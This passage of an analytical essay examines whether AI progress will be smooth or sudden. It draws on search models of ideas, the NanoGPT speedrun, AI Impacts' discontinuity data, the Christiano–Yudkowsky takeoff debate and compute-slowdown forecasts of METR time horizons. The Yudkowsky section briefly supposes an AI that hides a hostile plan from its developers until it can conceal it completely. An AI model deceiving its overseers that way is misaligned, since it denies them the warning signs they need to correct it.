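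The same research effort can therefore produce anything from explosive growth to a near standstill, depending on a distribution that nobody can observe directly. Jones also constructs a distribution in which a constant number of new ideas each year produces exponential growth, so growing effort isn't strictly necessary. He treats this distribution as a mathematical illustration, partly because it would imply much more inequality between firms than there is.

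Kortum's model predicts a constant number of valuable ideas each year, while Jones's predicts a rising number, so counting valuable ideas can distinguish the two. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. Kortum found no trend in US patents partly because he counted only inventions whose owners first sought protection in the US. Foreign patenting had grown, so including it would have produced an upward trend. The evidence favours Jones's model, but patent counts depend on law and business strategy as well as on ideas.

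### Do these models fit AI research?

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an automated research system whose developers had to generate and test about ten ideas for each successful one. It also cites another project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real advances, or about one in 240.

The best public record of such a search is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, a training contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Individual steps cut it by 5% to 32%. According to METR (2026), the time was down to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, after 77 records by 36 contributors. The records after the tenth cut the time by only about 2.5% each on average, so progress came much closer to a smooth curve.

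Many parts of the training process contributed, as the component model would predict for smooth progress. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture. Later ones came from changes to how it computes attention, how work is split between chips, and the low-level code that runs on them. METR judges that shallow or moderately difficult changes contributed a factor of about 21 to the total 31x speedup. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a factor of about 1.5. One breakthrough was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, which developers of much larger models have since adopted.

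But unlike in the models, improvements in the speedrun don't seem to have become harder to find. METR (2026) estimated in July that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI's assessment of the submitted changes. Both the effort behind each record and the size of the gain had stayed roughly steady since January 2025, which METR calls somewhat surprising. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 1,100 hours every time, so a constant amount of work each year would produce exponential progress. With an exponent of 1/3, each halving should instead take eight times as much total work as the last.

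This challenges the idea that AI progress needs exponentially growing effort, but the estimate is very uncertain. The record shows only the attempts that worked, and METR describes the AI's assessments as very speculative. The count of hours also excludes the people who developed techniques elsewhere, although techniques taken directly from other work produced 6.7x of the 31x speedup over the whole contest. Results from other contests suggest that gains do shrink. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found that the sizes of successive improvements in video game speedruns follow a power law very closely. It also applies the idea to machine-learning benchmarks, but even the longest-running of those had only around a dozen improvements.

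AI research also differs from the component model in ways that should make progress faster and bottlenecks less common. Researchers use theory, past results and small experiments to pick promising changes, whereas changes in the model are random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their model. The model also assumes that the costs of components add up, whereas many gains in AI multiply. Training time, for example, is the number of training steps multiplied by the time each step takes. Halving either one halves the total, however small it already is, so neither can dominate the total as a large cost can in the model.

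The design of AI systems also changes. McNerney and colleagues assume that the pattern of dependencies stays fixed and suggest that a new pattern would change the exponent. AI developers changed this pattern when they replaced the LSTM with the transformer, so a slope measured under the old design might not apply to the new one.

The search models assume that ideas are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It finds that each breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, increased the number of ideas the field could support, but that researchers used up the new ideas faster each time. Larger breakthroughs also leave fewer people exploring the alternatives that might lead to the next one, because they attract more of the field's attention.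 If so, doubling the number of researchers gives much less than twice as many independent attempts, and progress could come in waves instead of along a straight line. But a breakthrough also adds good ideas that weren't available before, which is one way researchers could avoid running out.

Rapid growth also makes progress less smooth. If research effort triples every year, about two-thirds of all attempts ever made took place in the past year, so the cumulative total evens out fluctuations much less than it does for beer. Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that the total's growth rate would have a standard deviation about 70% as large as that of yearly effort's growth rate.

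Applications of these models to AI are rare and mostly tentative. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses Jones's result to argue that AI might make ideas so easy to generate and test that their number grows faster than exponentially. The argument is speculative and concerns science in general rather than AI progress. METR has a simpler search model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree and AI agents can reach only some of them. This would explain why agents often do better than people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, though METR says the model need not be taken literally.

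Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation for smooth progress. They traced most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to just two changes, the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data. The benefits of both grow with the scale of training, and companies increased that scale gradually, so progress didn't come in the two enormous steps that the component model would predict. On this account, much of the smoothness comes from steady growth in training compute rather than from averaging over many independent discoveries.

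### Skills learned one at a time

Discrete steps could also add up to a smooth curve as an individual AI system gets larger. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills. In their model, a system either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant. Once a model has learned n skills, its remaining removable loss comes from all the skills it hasn't learned:

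loss ∝ Σ k^(−(a+1)) for k > n ≈ n^(−a)/a

The loss follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once. If a is 1 and the model has learned 100 skills, learning the next one removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, which is too little to see on most charts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to scarce training text. Either the size of the model or the amount of distinct text can limit n, and rereading the same text doesn't teach rare skills that are missing from it.

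Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on artificial datasets. They also found tentative evidence that skill frequencies in real language models follow a power law with roughly the right exponent. Later studies give some support for hidden steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by type of example and found sudden improvements that the average hid. It also cautions that a jump on one task may reflect several partly learned skills rather than a single new one.

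A smooth overall score is weak evidence about when any particular ability will appear. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, so a sudden gain in one ability may hardly move it. The index could keep rising in a straight line for years while AI still lacked one skill that a month-long project requires.

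## How often does technology jump or stall, and would AI?

The component model allows for both smooth curves and staircases, so only the historical record can show how common each is. The largest search for sudden jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020. AI Impacts wanted to know how likely AI is to jump suddenly on the way to human-level ability.

### A search for jumps

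The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora, according to the group's description of its methods, AI Impacts (2019). They ended up with 21 case studies and 38 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest Atlantic crossing. For each new data point, they calculated how many years early it had arrived:

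years early = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − (years since last value)

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the new value is 95 years early. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation works with logarithms.

They counted a jump as a discontinuity if it came at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if it came at least 100 years ahead. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

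The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Most were in noisy or patchy data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, since one event can affect several trends. Grace (2020) describes the ten events and discusses what might explain them.

| Event | What jumped | Years early | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
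| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351, for military loads | Planes finally had the range |
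| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Valuable site, new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, enormous spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, for weapons | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

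The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, which the fastest liners didn't average until about 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But planes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as ships, so the flight added sixteen years of improvement in planes to the Atlantic speed record at once.

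Grace points out that people could have predicted the missile jump. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and anyone who noticed this could have forecast a jump in the record once rockets were fast enough to make the crossing.

Some of these sizes depend on which curve the researchers extended. Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that is the right trend for the Great Eastern, it was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

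AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. A LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50.

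The jumps were also concentrated in measures that people weren't mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends for features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons jumped in power per weight, but they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

Large, robust discontinuities supplied 14% of all the progress in these trends, so the rest came in smaller jumps or gradually.

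### Steps and waits

Marketing researchers have tested whether a model with sudden jumps predicts technological progress better than a smooth curve does. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) collected performance records for 26 technologies in six markets, including lighting, car batteries and computer memory, and had enough data to use 25. In their "step and wait" model, performance stays flat for a while, then rises suddenly. The model estimates the size of the next step and the length of the next wait from data on that technology's history and on the other technologies.

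The researchers hid the last five years of each record and used each model to predict them. They ran the models once on performance data alone and once with extra information, such as how many technologies were competing in the market.

| Model | Median error, performance data only | Median error, with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
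| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The step and wait model did best. More surprisingly, with performance data alone, assuming no improvement for five years (the "no change" row) beat the exponential and all three of the S-curves they tried. Part of the reason is that they recorded the best product on sale each year, so the line stays flat until a company releases something better, regardless of progress in its laboratories. Charts of record-setting AI models also stay flat between releases.

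The advantage also depends on how one measures error. Measured as a percentage of performance, the error was 7% for the step and wait model with extra information, the exponential and two of the S-curves.

In this model, the long-run growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait. For magnetic storage, the typical step was an improvement of about 42% and the typical wait was 15 months, so progress looks nearly smooth over a few decades. For incandescent bulbs, the typical step was about 12% and the typical wait was nearly 20 years, so someone who watched them for a decade would probably have concluded that progress had ended.

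Sood and colleagues also found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double in performance. Kryder's law, a well-known rule of thumb for the technology, predicts about 13 months.

### Algorithms

Progress in algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to solve problems, is even less regular. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of operations it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for earlier ones.

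By that standard, families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm. About half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Chips got faster fairly smoothly over the same decades, but algorithms had rare, large gains.

One of their examples is arranging data in a tree to minimize search time. With the obvious method, the number of operations grows exponentially with n, the number of items. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to roughly n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker cut it to roughly n log n. For 1,000 items, the second improvement alone reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 100,000. Nobody has since found an exact method whose number of operations grows more slowly.

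Progress sometimes stops because no further improvement is possible. *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on this line of research, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems studied already have an algorithm that is mathematically optimal on this measure.

The results probably make AI research look more prone to stalling than it is. Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, whereas training a language model means searching for a good approximation, with no proven optimum. They also chose problems that textbook authors thought important, so obscure problems might show a different pattern. The gains did depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18% of families for problems with a thousand items, and in 43% for problems with a billion.

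### Airspeed, solar panels and nuclear power

The airspeed record jumped, then rose faster, then stalled. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by about 19 years' worth of progress. It then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965, and soon afterwards it stopped at about 2,200 mph.

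Neither slope would have given a good forecast. At 16 mph a year from 1903, the record would have been about 1,200 mph in 1976, roughly half the true figure. At 129 mph a year from 1976, it would have reached about 8,600 mph by 2026. The slopes also could not have been used to predict when people would stop paying for the next type of engine.

The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, halving roughly every five years. Nuclear power also entered commercial use in the 1950s, but its cost rose. Someone relying only on the general tendency of technologies to get cheaper would have made the same forecast for both and been badly wrong about nuclear power.

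### The economic argument for gradual progress

Paul Christiano argues that competition will prevent very large jumps in AI. World economic output currently doubles about every 25 years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI to produce a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. He has put the chance that a one-year doubling comes first at about 30%.

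The argument needs several premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a valuable technology is usually easier to build than the full version.
2. The worse version is nearly as valuable.
3. Many well-funded groups can see the prize and are competing for it.
4. Enough time passes between the two versions for people to put the worse one to use.

Suppose an AI that could do all of an accountant's work would earn $100 billion a year, while one that could do 80% of it would earn $50 billion and need a year less research. A company that waited for the full version would give up $50 billion, and would probably lose its customers to a rival that released the 80% version. Someone therefore builds the 80% version first, and someone else builds a 60% version before that, so no single invention produces a large jump in what AI can do.

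A premise failed in several of AI Impacts' ten events. Premise 2 was false for transatlantic flight, because a plane that could fly 95% of the way across the Atlantic was worthless for crossing it. Premise 3 failed for nuclear weapons, because by the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune on them. The Manhattan Project then cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The premises seem much more likely to hold for AI, because companies already earn billions from systems that can't do most jobs, and everyone knows that systems that could do them would be very valuable.

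Sood and colleagues' data partly support Christiano's argument. When more technologies competed in a market, each one improved in smaller steps, as he would expect. But the waits between steps also got longer, which doesn't follow from his argument. Sood and colleagues measured competition by the number of rival technologies, not by the money or people behind them, so this is only a rough test.

It's often unclear how crowded a field is, which weakens premise 3. Before the Wright brothers, few people were seriously working on powered planes, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group makes a breakthrough in AI with an unfamiliar method, a defender of the argument could say afterwards that AI was crowded but that this method wasn't. The argument is testable only if its defenders define the field in advance.

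### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in an online chat, published with the discussion that followed as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). His main objection is that gradual changes in a technology can have abrupt consequences. He compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. After g generations, one neutron has become

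N = k^g

If k is 0.999, about 0.00005 neutrons remain per starting neutron after 10,000 generations, so the reaction has died out. If k is 1.001, there are about 22,000. The two values differ by only 0.2%, so an engineer could raise k slowly and smoothly and still get a sudden result.

He also argues that a technology can have nearly all the ingredients of a later one but much less effect. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have had far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Some abilities may also be useful only when complete. An AI that could hide only 95% of a hostile plan from its developers would have good reason to wait, so they wouldn't see a smaller version of the danger first.

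Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for anything like economic usefulness, whereas companies work directly on making AI useful in that way. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison is still evidence of what is possible, because evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into something much more general by changing relatively few genes. That is a fair point, but it gives little idea of how likely AI developers are to find such a change before they have built many useful systems without it.

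Yudkowsky's third reply is that after any jump, people can find a gradual history leading up to it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same reactor was almost able to, so it could be counted as its own precursor. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in how well computers played, even though most of its methods already existed. Predicting that there will be a precursor is therefore a weak prediction unless it includes how much earlier the precursor will come and what it will be able to do.

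The same problem affects claims about jumps, because people can always find a measure that jumped. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of those scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the usual formula. AI Impacts excludes such cases. It found the arguments for a jump around AGI "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

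The two men also disagree about how well Yudkowsky's view has predicted AI progress. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano says that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 one could have drawn from Yudkowsky's views were "much more wrong than right".

Economic data may not resolve the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano in time to be useful. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI abruptly ends that trend, because regulation and slow adoption will limit the economic effects of earlier systems. Normal growth is therefore very weak evidence against his view, though a doubling of world output in four years would be strong evidence for Christiano's.

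### Expected paths and actual paths

A forecaster can draw a smooth curve while expecting a jump. Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 0 and rises by 5 points a year through routine work. One breakthrough would add 50 points at once. It will certainly come within ten years, and every moment in that period is equally likely. The expected score after t years is

5t + 50 · (t/10) = 10t

This is a straight line that reaches 50 after five years, but the actual score then will be either 25, if the breakthrough hasn't come, or 75, if it has.

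The difference affects arrival dates. Suppose the milestone is a score of 75, which the expected line reaches after seven and a half years. If the breakthrough comes in the first five years, the actual score reaches 75 at five years. Otherwise, it passes 75 on the day of the breakthrough. The milestone therefore has a 50% chance of arriving two and a half years earlier than on the expected line, and a 25% chance of arriving later.

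If five years go by without the breakthrough, the measured trend will be only 5 points a year, and someone who extends it will forecast 5 more for the next year. That forecast leaves out the chance of a breakthrough in the next year, which will have risen to 20% and will bring the expected gain to 15 points.

If there were ten independent breakthroughs worth 5 points each instead of one worth 50, the expected line would be the same, but the typical deviation from it after five years would shrink from 25 points to about 8. Whether AI still needs one big idea or many small ones therefore affects how much anyone should trust the average forecast much more than it affects the forecast itself.

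### AI's record since 2020

The AI trends that AI Impacts examined end by 2018 and contain no discontinuity. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984, and the most noticeable departure, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. The image-recognition network AlexNet was also only a few years ahead, though there were just two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Grace herself says that two AI trends aren't many.

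Since then, scores on single benchmarks have often risen suddenly, but this can happen even when ability is improving steadily, because each score follows an S-curve. Suppose a model scores 5% on a benchmark when its capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is 6 points below the benchmark's difficulty, and 95% when it is 6 points above. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score would go from 5% to 95% in about ten months. Someone who followed only that benchmark would see years of very low scores and then a sudden jump.

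A jump in the whole index would be much stronger evidence, but there hasn't been one of the size AI Impacts looked for. The best score rose 6 points a year before reasoning models, so a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of 60 points at once. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Fable 5, it rose only 32.5 points in total.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ten years is a high threshold for something that improves so quickly. METR's time-horizon series is only seven years long, so a ten-year jump would have to exceed all the progress in it. Even a one-year jump would matter a lot. At a doubling time of 89 to 131 days, a year of progress multiplies the time horizon by between 7 and 17. A single release that jumped a year ahead would raise a 12-hour time horizon to between 83 and 206 hours, or from about two weeks of work to more than a month.

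Real departures from the time-horizon trend have been smaller than that. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with less than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released under three months earlier. At the same doubling times, that puts Opus 4.6 roughly one and a half to three months ahead of the trend. The two models' confidence intervals overlap so much that the lead might be measurement error.

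The ECI's growth rate clearly more than doubled in 2024 without a jump, though Grace noticed that sharp changes in growth rate usually come with one. Of the 15 AI Impacts trends that changed speed, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as at least one of the changes. The ECI's faster growth was enough to change forecasts by years, because a milestone 30 points away would take five years to reach at the old rate and just over two at the new one.

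## What happens to the trend if its inputs grow more slowly?

Compute grew exponentially the whole time METR's time horizon was rising along its trend line. If companies can no longer buy chips at that pace, anyone extending the line has to estimate how much progress will slow. That depends on how research turns inputs into new ideas, which economists describe with an equation.

### The idea production function

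Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster for as long as it kept them. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed the equation for new ideas. One way to write his version is

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which for AI can stand for algorithmic efficiency. E is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the amount of experimental compute, and θ is a constant.

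λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the rate of new ideas rises when the input rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. When λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to produce ideas twice as fast.

β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as A grows. If β is 0, a constant research effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

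Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g_A = θ · E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, so in the long run

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

Growth moves towards this rate by itself. If ideas are growing faster than that, A^β grows faster than E^λ and the growth of ideas slows down. If they are growing more slowly, it speeds up. A field that doubles its staff overnight and then goes back to hiring at its old rate therefore progresses faster for a while, but eventually returns to its previous growth rate.

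Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. If research effort grows by 10% a year, ideas grow by 5% a year. If the effort stops growing, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes four times as much total work as the one before. McNerney and colleagues' equation for falling costs has the same form, with A equal to one divided by the cost and β equal to γd*.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued, but each now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

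Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts this into a value of β, assuming λ is 1. An 18-fold rise over four or five decades is 6 or 7% a year. Chip density grew by 35% a year, so β is about 0.2. The same method gives a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

Chips were the easiest of these cases, despite the 18-fold rise in research effort. Each percentage point of growth in research effort brought five points of growth in chip density, where β is 0.2, compared with a third of a point of growth when β is 3.

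The main challenge to Bloom and colleagues' findings is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth left over after accounting for patents fell. If this is right, research is as productive as ever and something else is slowing economic growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many artificial researchers would therefore do less for the economy than Bloom and colleagues' findings imply.

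Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since a patent can cover a new drug or a small change to a bottle cap. The challenge also applies more to the figure for the whole economy than to Moore's law, where the measure of progress is transistors. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object to using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain, to measure innovation. Their objection doesn't affect the chip figures.

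Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years, so dividing this year's progress by this year's researchers can be misleading. This problem does apply to chips. But if the delay is constant and research effort grows steadily, the delay changes the level of that ratio but not its trend, and β comes out about the same.

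A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is counting on further doublings, so the effort per doubling is the right thing to measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* does make a fair objection to the word "harder". Chips had become 32 million times as dense, so nobody should be surprised that doubling the density again takes more people than it did in 1970.

None of these values of β is for AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each 1% improvement kept taking about 16 hours of work. That would put β near zero, but the estimate was very uncertain.

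### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used Jones's equation to work out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's trend. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Doubling the efficiency of training is then worth exactly as much as doubling the compute. Let ε be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, meaning the percentage by which the horizon rises when C rises by 1% and A stays fixed. The growth rates are related by

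g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

They also assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Finally, they assume that companies divide their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions. Both kinds then grow at the same rate as total research compute, g, and

g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

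From 2019 to 2025, g_Y and g were both roughly constant. Since λ and β are constants too, ε must also have been constant. If it stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon will remain proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate will halve the time horizon's.

Suppose compute growth slows from 4x a year (two doublings) to 2x a year (one doubling). The growth rate has halved, so a time horizon that was doubling every 7 months would now double every 14. The table shows the results for other slowdowns.

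| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4x | 7 months |
| 3x | 9 months |
| 2x | 14 months |
| 1.5x | 24 months |

If compute stops growing altogether, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly, and the time horizon no longer has a fixed doubling time.

The formula gives growth rates after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the new supply of compute. Whitfill and colleagues say that half of this adjustment takes only months, but in Jones's formula this half-life depends on β. If compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, the half-life is about seven months if β is 1 but about three years if β is 0.2, as for Moore's law. With the lower β, algorithms would keep improving quickly for some time after compute growth slowed, so the effect on the trend would be gentler at first.

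### A test on two families of models

Researchers can check whether ε is constant without waiting for a slowdown. If a company trains several models of different sizes with the same methods, A is fixed and only C varies. If ε is constant, plotting the models' time horizons against C on logarithmic axes should give a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families that span about four orders of magnitude in training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. They allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single shared slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

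The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size differed between models. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a well-proportioned training run would have needed to reach the same loss. The R² rose to 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

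Some flattening remained, and a slightly curved line fits even better. If the true relationship is curved, a slowdown causes longer delays, because each further gain in the time horizon takes a larger multiple of compute. The delay in reaching a one-week horizon is seven years with the curved line, compared with two years with the straight one.

The results support a constant ε, but they come from only two families of models. They also don't test the more doubtful half of the argument, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Training models of different sizes with one set of methods doesn't show where new methods come from.

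OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 allows a rough check of the whole formula. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI. With that ratio and a slope of 0.454, the time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. The two actually grew at nearly the same rate.

### A month-long task in 2033?

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025. In those plans, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They assumed the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue afterwards, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018.

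With these inputs, the time horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because models reach any given task length later than they do at 50%, so more of the doublings fall in the slow period. For example, if growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend puts at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that it puts at the start of 2033 arrives five years late.

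An obvious objection is that the main version of the model ignores researchers. Given the same compute, a company with none would make as much algorithmic progress as one with a thousand. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, giving it two-thirds of the weight in research, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

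The difference is small because staff numbers were growing much more slowly than compute. Labour would matter far more if AI systems, whose numbers could grow much faster, did much of the research and if labour could replace compute in experiments. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write in a note for METR that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Steady growth in compute and in the time horizon also doesn't prove that one caused the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates. Recent data give some reason to doubt the causal link. METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 means that the time horizon grew about 7x a year. If the relationship in OpenAI's earlier record had held, compute would have grown about as fast, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year. Falling compute prices explain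 only part of the gap. Reinforcement learning, or benchmarks that increasingly resemble training tasks, could account for the rest, and the model includes neither.

That speedup also weakens the forecast of a delay. Even on the slowest of METR's January 2026 slopes, the time horizon reaches a work-month in February 2028, about when compute growth would slow under OpenAI's 2025 plan. This fits Becker's later view that remarkable milestones will come before any slowdown matters. Writing as joelbkr, he also says AI labour could outweigh the slowdown.

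### Is compute growth slowing?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This is slower than during the surge of 2023. If a company's research compute grew at the same rate, and its time horizon kept growing as fast as its compute, the horizon would double every nine months instead of every seven.

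The leading companies have been growing faster than the industry. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, but a company's compute can grow faster than the total supply only if its share increases. A company that started with 10% of all new computing power and increased its share 1.6x a year would have all of it within five years.

Chip supply is still rising quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. The limit on supply was very uncertain in 2024, when Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 chip makers could supply enough chips for a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

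Chips are useless without buildings, memory and electricity, and large sites take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that these delays would slow the growth of compute. Investors facing uncertain returns will prefer to build a cluster, sell what it produces and then decide whether to build a bigger one. Each increase in size lengthens the wait before the next decision. Microsoft has cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because of similar delays, with other companies late in delivering capacity.

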